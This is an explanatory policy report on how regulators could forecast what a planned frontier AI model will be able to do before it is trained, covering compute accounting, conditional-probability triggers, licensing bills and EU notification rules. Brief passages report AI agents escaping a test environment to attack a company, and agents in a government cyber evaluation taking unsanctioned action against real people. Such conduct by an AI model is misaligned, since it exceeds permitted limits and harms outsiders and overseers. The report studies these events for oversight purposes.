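# Government capability forecasts for frontier AI models before they are trained

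## What a government capability forecast is, and why it would be made before training

A government capability forecast is a public body's estimate, made before a developer starts training an AI model, of what the model will be able to do once trained. The estimate is stated as a probability or a range. A hypothetical forecast might give a 30 per cent chance that the finished model will complete more than half of a given set of hacking tasks without human help. The public body bases its forecast on the developer's training plan, which covers how much computation the developer intends to use, the training data, the model's design and its intended purpose. This report uses "regulator" for any public body that makes these forecasts, including a safety institute with no power to compel anyone.

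Forecasting a model's capabilities before training addresses a problem of timing. Testing is the direct way to find out whether a model is dangerous, but a safety duty that depends on test results cannot begin until there is a model to test, and some harm may occur before the results are in. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists ways a model can do damage before any public release, including misuse by people inside the company, theft by outsiders, and harmful actions the system takes on its own. Harm can also develop more slowly when the developer uses the new model in its own research to help build the next one.

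Events in 2026 gave some support to these worries. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees already use the model for practical work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restructured its research systems after the incident, and now holds that developers should train frontier models, the most advanced ones, without live internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) of risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

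METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the difference. The range is wide, and Anthropic redacted part of METR's analysis, including its treatment of possible bottlenecks. But if the central figure is even roughly right, a model can help develop its successor well before an outside tester sees either.

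A duty that depends on the amount of computation avoids this delay, because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But computation is a poor guide to ability. A capability forecast is meant to provide something closer to a test result then, when the model is still only a plan.

### What happens in a training run

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Training adjusts the parameters until the model does well on examples. In pre-training, the first and usually general stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then turns this predictor into a usable system, sometimes through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. A training run is all of this computation,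 from the start of pre-training to the end of post-training.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, a developer would need around 10,000 of these chips running for a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer can estimate the total beforehand from the model's architecture and the quantity of data, and has a strong reason to do so, because Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation alone for a run of that size costs about $70 million.

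They advised regulators to count pre-training only. At the time, post-training usually took around 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. In a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts from many countries, the law firm Trowers attributes recent advances in mathematics, coding and autonomous work to new training methods "rather than simply making models larger". The advice is therefore dated, because a training plan that gave only the pre-training figure would leave out much of the training that now improves models.

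To find out what a finished model can do, testers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One recent example is DualChem, 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. The company Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the roughly 30 models that Scale tried were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 per cent of the time. (The testing centre was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, until its renaming in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI. Older documents have the shorter acronym.)

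A scaling law relates the size of a training run to the resulting model's performance. Researchers train a series of models, record how the error falls as computation, parameters and data increase, and fit a curve to the points. They can then extend the curve to predict the error of a model larger than any in the series. The best-established curves concern the error in predicting text, which is not a direct measure of a model's ability to do any particular task.

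A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes typical examples from developers' own policies, such as the ability to help someone develop biological weapons and the ability to automate AI research. These descriptions are not specific enough to score a model against. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI set itself the goal of attaching a set of tests to each threshold and deciding in advance which results would count as crossing it. A forecast also needs these criteria, because without them neither the regulator nor the developer can say afterwards whether it was right.

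### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Training compute is simple to calculate, and governments have used it to set regulatory thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, but argue against using them to decide what safeguards a model needs. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others ability has appeared to jump while the error fell gradually. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that changes made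 after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and a count of pre-training FLOP would miss these improvements.

A capability forecast starts from the same count and uses whatever else is in the plan to predict what the model will be able to do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wanted something similar in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They were looking for a legal definition that would let developers know, before building a model, whether regulation would cover it. They concluded that no rigorous method existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities, and offered a compute threshold as one simple substitute.

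Another option from Anderljung and colleagues comes close to a forecast. A regulator would take the most capable model already shown to be safe and exempt any planned model that it expected to perform worse. That expectation could be wrong, because a run that uses less computation and less data may still produce the stronger model if it has a better algorithm. The information a regulator would need to tell a trivial difference from a risky one may also be "highly sensitive and difficult to interpret". Their verdict on the available methods is three years old and open to revision, but better statistics will not remove the information problem, which arises from regulating a company that has secrets.

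Government institutes now mostly test finished models. In October 2026, AISI was evaluating new models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. AISI said in 2024 that its quick automated tests take a few days, while expert probing and studies with human participants can take several weeks. Test results are firmer than forecasts, but they also depend on test conditions. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computation an agent may use during a test changes its measured ability, so a forecast of a test result has to specify those conditions. Testing also has dangers. AISI disclosed the same year that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

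AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the clearest published example of this kind of government work. It covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems, in fields including cyber security, chemistry, biology and the ability to work autonomously. For most of the results, each model attempted each task ten times, and the charts show the best result to date. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in late 2023 and more than 40 per cent of the time by mid-2025.

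The report states that it "should not be read as a forecast", although it remarks that the trend may plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years. It also acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what the models can do at their best. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, likewise says the report is "not a prediction about the future", nor an assessment of real-world risks today. The report's purpose, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), is to show what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do". Because the report avoids comparing particular models or developers, extending its trend lines would tell a reader about the frontier in general, but nothing about a specific model that a company plans to train.

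Forecasting the progress of the whole field, the remaining activity, has the same limit. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical predictions for 2025 from a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027 that they had helped to write. They found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure was nearer 75 per cent. This is useful for a government that wants to know how many years it has. But a field forecast could correctly predict that some developer will cross a cyber threshold within a year and still not help an official who is reviewing training plans to decide which of several planned runs will do it.

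### Why the regulator would make its own

A regulator could ask the developer for its own forecast, since it will usually have one, but the developer has a stake in the answer. If a high forecast brings delay and expensive security, the company has a reason to choose the low end of the range its staff think defensible, even without anyone lying. AISI argues similarly about tests, saying that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest, and adds that a state body can draw on national security information. The argument seems stronger for forecasts, because a second laboratory can repeat a test, but nobody can check a forecast for a model that does not exist until the training run is under way. Even for tests, companies currently do much of the work themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*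 reported in November 2026.

The developer, however, knows more. It has the results of its own earlier runs, knows which changes to the algorithm worked, and can examine models that no outsider has seen. By Mowshowitz's account of the METR investigation, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from a single jump, the rate of progress had not changed, but the acceleration became plain when METR added Anthropic's internal models. METR's staff specialize in measuring AI progress, yet without the internal data they had not expected the acceleration to be substantial. A regulator that fitted its curves to released models would probably underestimate progress too.

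A regulator also cannot count on access to developers' models and systems. AISI receives models under voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express reports that AISI said in a September 2026 letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the same month, proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and notes that the heads of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. The proposal is mainly about risks from internal use, but the same access would reduce the forecaster's disadvantage, though not eliminate it. Anderljung and colleagues point out a further risk, that a regulator relying on industry for expertise may come to share industry's views.

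### Whether any government has published one

A brief search on 4 December 2026 found no government body that had published a forecast of what a named, planned training run would produce. The search covered recent news and a 25 November copy of AISI's list of its own posts, but not the websites of the US testing centre or the EU's AI Office, so it is weak evidence that no such forecast exists. The listed posts that assess particular models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, cover models that developers had already trained. The list also contains no second *Trends Report*, although the government had said the report would become a regular publication.

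The closest thing to a forecast in AISI's published practice is its use of scaling laws to choose which systems to test. In 2024, AISI explained that these laws gave it a rough way to identify systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The method predicts ability from computation, but only well enough to draw up a list, and AISI acknowledged that it could miss other risky systems.

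Governments may also have made forecasts and kept them private. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI wrote that until December 2025 it had mainly shared its results inside government and with AI companies. The US government has kept its framework for evaluating frontier models largely secret. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the group Protect Democracy went to court for the framework and obtained 132 pages of records that revealed only a small part of it.

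## Deciding what the forecast is used for

An official setting up a forecast should first decide what will happen if it predicts high capabilities, because that determines how accurate it has to be. A forecast that is accurate enough to choose which models to test first may be far too rough to justify stopping a company from training one. Existing proposals would use the forecast, in rising order of force, to warn the government of what is coming, trigger extra safeguards, decide whether a developer may start a training run, or help enforce a limit on how fast capabilities grow.

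A forecast can raise a false alarm by predicting a dangerous ability that the model turns out to lack, or it can miss one that the model has. Developers usually bear the delay and extra security that follow a false alarm, while a miss mostly harms the public. The proposals also differ in whether the government would make its own forecast, check the developer's, or only receive it, though under most of them it would do no more than check.

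### Early warning

A forecast used as a warning commits no one to act. If the government learns that a model with much stronger hacking skills may exist by spring, it can use the time to line up testers and brief the agencies that defend public networks. In 2023, GovAI proposed a pilot scheme of this kind for the UK, in which developers would share information about their models and the government's only role would be to receive it. Haydn Belfield's January 2025 paper on what developers should share before and during training goes further and suggests checking the capability a developer expects against the compute and data it plans to use. A developer that expected only a slightly better model from a training run ten times the size of its last one would have to explain why.

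In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes making something similar compulsory. The first of his five principles for AI legislation is a requirement to assess risks. Companies would have to do this before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An assessment written before training has to include some kind of forecast, which the developer would write and independent auditors would check.

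Mowshowitz supports the audits but doubts that they would stop a developer from gaming the exercise. He thinks Anthropic has already shown how a developer might do this, by writing one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, while keeping a separate policy of its own. An auditor who saw only the framework written for the law could find nothing wrong with it and still not know what the company expected its next model to do.

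A forecast can be useful for early warning even if it contains large errors in the predicted level of ability. Errors in the date matter more, because testers have to be free when the model arrives. A false alarm wastes some of their time and public money. Repeated false alarms do more damage, because officials will stop acting on them. If the forecast misses a capability, the government is about as prepared as it would have been without a forecast, unless a low forecast had persuaded it to drop other preparations, which would leave the public less protected.

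### A trigger for extra safeguards

Many safety proposals tie safeguards to abilities a model has already shown in tests. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by the economist Jason Abaluck (2026), argues that these abilities may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after another, unmeasured ability has become dangerous. Abaluck wants regulators to act on forecasts instead.

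In Abaluck's proposal, a government agency or its contractor makes the forecast itself. It builds a set of AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster independently estimates the probability of specified harms over the next one, three, six and twelve months, and a high enough estimate triggers regulatory action. The best human forecasters still do better than AI models given similar information, so Abaluck would add human forecasts until the models catch up.

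Each estimate is a conditional probability, the chance that one thing happens given that another does. The condition is needed because forecasters may otherwise factor in how they expect the regulator to react. Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it goes ahead, and the regulator has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If a stopped project does no harm, the overall probability of disaster is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 per cent. An official who saw only that figure might conclude that there was no need to step in. The official needs the probability of disaster if the project continues, which is still 20 per cent.

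Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market, and lists five things that it must fix. His example concerns an imagined future OpenAI model, GPT-7:

- **Condition:** OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for outside software before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards such as screening customers who ask about high-risk biology.
- **Outcome and severity:** an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people.
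- **Deadline:** 1 June 2029.
- **Scope:** deaths anywhere in the world count.
- **Causal role:** the incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially.

For a decision before training, the condition would have to change to something like "the developer completes this run as planned". The outcome is also a problem, because nobody can judge a forecaster's record on disasters that have never happened. Abaluck proposes that the forecasters also predict more frequent events, including release dates, security incidents short of disaster, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. A benchmark prediction is a capability forecast, and the regulator can compare it with the real score within months.

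Abaluck acknowledges that conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which action would help. Suppose developers tend to leave off safeguards only when they know that a model is weak. Models released without safeguards would then do little harm, and a forecaster could correctly give a low probability of harm for such releases. That forecast would not show that a strong model is safe without safeguards.

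Abaluck has in mind a pause on further frontier development, which is much more forceful than a demand for better security. Human auditors would examine the project during the pause. Work could resume once the estimated probability that resuming would lead to disaster had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period, so that a single stray estimate couldn't end the pause.

But if the developer changes nothing and the auditors learn nothing new, the forecasters will keep producing much the same estimate. In practice, the developer would have to alter its plan or add safeguards to end the pause. That seems reasonable when the forecast is right. But forecasters who are biased towards high estimates could hold up a safe project indefinitely, and the project would never produce the evidence that they were wrong.

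Abaluck leaves the threshold for action to a separate analysis. He thinks a risk of extinction above 10 per cent within the next year would clearly require immediate action, but he also says that a modest level of existential risk could justify a shutdown. He wants a rule, fixed in advance, for combining several risks into one headline number, and one option he gives is to use the largest single risk. That option could greatly understate the overall risk. With five independent risks of 4 per cent each (invented figures), the headline number would be 4 per cent, although the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 per cent.

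For milder triggers, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning at least gives a starting point. Let *p* be the chance that the finished model crosses a capability threshold, *L* the expected loss if it does so without extra safeguards, *r* the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth requiring when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

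In an invented training plan, safeguards cost $30 million and would prevent half of a $2 billion loss. The break-even probability is 30 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 3 per cent. If the regulator forecasts a 10 per cent chance, it should require the safeguards, and would still be right to do so if the true chance were only 5 per cent. A forecast well away from the break-even point can therefore be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right decision. A false alarm costs the developer $30 million, while a miss exposes the public to the full $2 billion loss, less whatever the victims can recover from the developer.

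The weak part of the calculation is *L*, the assumed loss. An official can defensibly estimate the damage from a bank's computers going down, but there is no agreed monetary value for the worst outcomes on Abaluck's list, and small changes in *L* would move the threshold a long way. Developers would also have more reason to hide information once it could stop their work. Abaluck proposes penalties for deliberate concealment, up to loss of permission to train and criminal liability.

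### Permission to start the run

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full scheme for approving frontier models. Under approval regulation, a firm cannot sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator agrees. The scheme is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. Any developer planning a run above a large compute threshold would need a Training Authorization before starting. The authorization would specify the model's details, a timetable, "estimates of capability progression", and verification of the agreed safety and security measures. The developer would make the estimates, and the regulator would have to check them before approving the run.

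Approval to train is only the first stage. During training, the regulator sets requirements for legal release, and the developer plans the experiments it will conduct afterward to show that the model meets them. A regulator that underestimated the model at the start would get another chance to stop its release. But that chance comes too late to prevent theft or unapproved use inside the company, which is part of why *Certified Safe* recommends that oversight begin early in development.

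According to the report, American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. Aircraft certification shows that a regulator can examine a complicated product without stopping an industry. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator could make the right decision about an AI model before training begins, because engineers can predict how an aircraft will fly from its design far better than anyone can predict what a model will do from its training plan.

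Belfield's July 2025 paper proposes moving in steps from prior notice to a risk assessment and then to required approval. The government would begin by receiving information and would have to check forecasts by the time its approval was required. This order would allow the regulator to build up a record of forecasts and results before anyone's business depended on them. Under Abaluck's scheme, developers above a compute or capability threshold would also need authorization for runs whose forecast risk exceeded a set level, and the regulator would rely on its own forecast.

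Deciding whether to permit a run leaves less room for forecast error than deciding whether to require safeguards, because refusing permission costs more. Suppose that delaying the run in the invented plan by six months would cost $600 million and prevent 80 per cent of the same $2 billion loss. The break-even probability for the delay is 600 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 37.5 per cent. With its forecast of 10 per cent, the regulator should require the safeguards and let the run start. That decision is still right if the forecast is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If it is wrong by a factor of four, the true chance could be 2.5 per cent, too low to justify even the safeguards, or 40 per cent, which would justify the delay.

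In a race between developers, a delay may do more harm than the money lost suggests. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how far the model's aims match those its developer intends). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A mistaken refusal could hand a developer's lead to a rival whose planned model the regulator had underestimated. Customers would also have to wait for a model that might have been useful and safe.

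Regulators get much more blame for a mistaken approval, which harms the public, than for a mistaken refusal, because nobody sees the model that a refusal prevented. They therefore have a reason to overestimate a model's capabilities, just as developers have a reason to underestimate them. In the same article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator, yet Amodei says nothing about how to keep the officials themselves in line. An independent forecast is worth having only if the regulator's own bias is visible, which requires recording its forecasts and comparing them with what happened.

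The rules must also say what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. *Certified Safe* notes that Congress began requiring evidence of drug safety in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the same weakness in a proposed framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the requirement depends on the agency's capacity to keep up. If a missed deadline counted as permission to train, an overloaded regulator could approve runs it had never assessed, putting the public at risk, whereas if it counted as refusal, developers would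 be held up by the regulator's lack of staff.

### A limit on the pace of progress

A pace limit covers successive models from the whole industry. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Whoever enforces such a limit has to know beforehand which planned training runs would exceed that level.

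Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, largely avoids this problem. The wait starts once a model exists, so people can study the model itself instead of relying on a forecast. He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and would let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work.

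His separate principle on pacing the frontier would, according to Common Dreams, require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. This would need a forecast if the thresholds require safeguards that are adequate for a company's next model, because somebody would have to predict what that model will be able to do. Tests are enough if the safeguards only have to be adequate for the current model. Amodei's risk assessments would leave the prediction to the developer and the checking to outsiders.

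The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would give the government a more direct power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and sought comments on the forthcoming text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on 2 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a clause of the bill that would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. Since the company would specify the bounds, it would presumably also make any forecast behind them, and CAISI would check it.

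Limiting capabilities would give the regulator a very different job from limiting inputs. To bound capability growth, CAISI would need an agreed measure of capability, and the developer would need to predict a planned model's score on that measure before committing money to the run. Inputs such as compute are easier to count, and California's governor has recommended a limit of this kind. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a proposed power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that the state would do this by capping the computing power a company can devote to AIs doing AI research. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendation.

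A regulator that caps inputs still needs a forecast, because it has to decide what level of input corresponds to an acceptable rate of progress. Researchers often combine the two main sources of progress into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some starting date. Suppose a regulator wants effective compute to grow no more than fourfold a year and expects better algorithms to contribute a doubling. It would then allow training compute to double as well. If algorithms improve fourfold instead, effective compute can grow eightfold without any developer breaking the rule. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that a regulator could easily underestimate algorithmic progress in this way.

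A pace limit can tolerate random errors about individual models better than it can tolerate a shared bias. If the regulator's forecast is a little too high for one model and a little too low for another, the industry's overall pace may still be close to what the regulator intended. If its method underestimates every model, all developers will go too fast until someone corrects the method, which puts the public at risk. A method that overestimates every model holds back the whole industry and the people who would have benefited from its products. Developers outside the jurisdiction would also gain ground, which matters because Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months.

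### How the bills in Congress would use a forecast

Two other bills broadly resemble the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill would ban superintelligent AI. The last column of the table lists where a forecast made before training might help.

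| Bill | Main approach | Who examines the models | Possible use for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, power to block release, bounds on growth or inputs | Government evaluators inside companies | Keeping a planned run within a capability bound |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model before release | Independent verification organisations | Early warning to evaluators |
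| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Disclosures about recursive self-improvement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition, and a pause on advanced development until rules exist | A new cabinet-level agency | Judging whether a planned run would be illegal |

MONITOR's licence applies to release, so the licensing decision can rest on tests of a finished model. FRONTIER also seems mainly to cover finished models. Its July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) weighs the "anticipated benefits" of a model "made available or used" in commerce against its catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the revised version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. If these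 disclosures covered a developer's plans, the government would receive the developer's forecast and the auditors might check it.

The ban depends most heavily on prediction, although it doesn't mention forecasts. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also meets the first part of the definition if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A developer would therefore have to predict what its model could do and what others could modify it to do. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

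The new agency would monitor models at every stage for dangerous capabilities, but the summary of the bill doesn't give it the job of telling a developer in advance whether a planned run would be legal. Without such advice, the developer would have to make the forecast at its own legal risk. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would also face the difficulty of deciding when improvements across a broad enough range of abilities become unacceptable. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

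The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay much too long, given the speed of AI progress. CAISI could at least use the delay to make trial forecasts with nothing at stake, if developers were willing to show it their training plans.

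## Obtaining the training plan

A regulator needs the training plan to make a forecast, but neither EU nor US federal law gives it a complete plan before training begins. EU law comes closest because developers of the largest models must tell the European Commission how much computation they expect to use, but they can usually withhold the rest of the plan at that stage.

### What the European Commission can learn

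Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model that passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The current text of the Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer at most two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice can therefore come before training if the developer already knows how large the run will be.

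In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total computing power for a large run before pre-training starts, since they allocate it in advance. If the estimate passes the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer that finished its estimate the day before the run could therefore send the notice 13 days into training and still meet the two-week limit, although the Act also says "without delay". That would be too late for a forecast meant to help decide whether the run should start.

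The guidelines on general-purpose AI do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown (2026) dates them 18 July 2026, which may be an error for 18 July 2025, so an official should check whether there is a later version.

The notice itself contains little. The developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and describes how it reached it. The guidelines offer two methods. One counts the operations that the model's design requires. For a standard language model this comes to roughly

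*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects it. The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed the developer actually achieves.

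In the invented training plan, the developer intends to pre-train a model on 60 trillion tokens, using 250 billion parameters for each token. The first formula gives 6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Post-training adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The plan uses 40,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The second formula then gives a training time of about 109 days.

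The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. For the invented plan, the true total could lie between 1.05 × 10²⁶ and 1.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This uncertainty hardly matters for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a forecaster would want to know which end of the range was more likely.

The developer must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data (training examples written by another model), even if the developer later discards some of that data. But the developer may leave out the compute that trained a parent model used in distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. A small model that learned from a very strong parent could therefore be much more capable than one would expect from the compute its developer reports.

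The developer may also leave out experiments that improve the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The guidelines do not explain how to count an experiment whose lessons an AI system learns and applies. Read literally, the exemption does not cover such experiments, so two developers with similar research programmes could file quite different totals depending on how much of their research they had automated.

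These accounting rules also determine who has to file. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists laws and bills in Europe and several US states that impose duties based on development costs or computing power. The EU threshold is low by current standards. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission could receive many notices about models far from the frontier, each containing one number and a method.

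Annex XI of the Act requires developers to keep much more technical documentation, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, training methods, main design choices, data, compute and training time. A forecaster would want most of this. But developers draw up the documentation for models they place on the market, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, receives it on request. The regulator can therefore get records of past runs, which are useful for building a forecasting method, but has no clear right to the plan for the next one.

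Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act. The Commission could argue that it needs a training plan to judge whether a developer is managing systemic risk throughout the model's life. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, so a request for the plan before that run starts would be harder to justify.

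A developer that contests its model's classification has to submit much more with its notice. The Commission expects it to describe the model's anticipated capabilities, including forecast benchmark scores, and strongly advises it to include the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques and how it expects the model to use tools. This is close to a full training plan. But only developers who think their model is weaker than its compute suggests have a reason to submit one, and the regulator most needs plans for the strongest models.

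The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to make forecasts. They divide each systemic risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The estimates cover a company's models as a series, so a signatory does not have to predict what any particular training run will produce.

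An official at the AI Office would therefore have to ask for the rest of the plan informally. The guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training, and a developer may agree if answering questions early makes a later investigation less likely.

### The reporting rule that the United States proposed

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out Executive Order 14110 that would have given the government earlier notice. A company would have had to report to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. The rule would also have covered anyone who had, or planned to acquire, a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second.

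The first report would have been short. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's current and planned training, its security, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau wanted to ask about security because, it said, the government could not rely on a model without knowing whether it would withstand a cyberattack (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*).

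Six months would have been enough time to make a forecast and act on it, but with quarterly reporting, a company could plan and start a run between two reports. Still, the proposal explicitly covered planned activity and let the government ask follow-up questions. It is unclear whether the EU notice does either for a run that hasn't started.

The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction that had led to the proposal, and the reports never became compulsory.

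### What US law requires now

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, tells federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model "under development" counts as a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

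The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber abilities to decide whether a model is covered, and it cannot benchmark a model that doesn't exist. Even if the words "under development" include a model that a company has only planned, the government would have to forecast the model's score to classify it, and the order does not mention forecasts.

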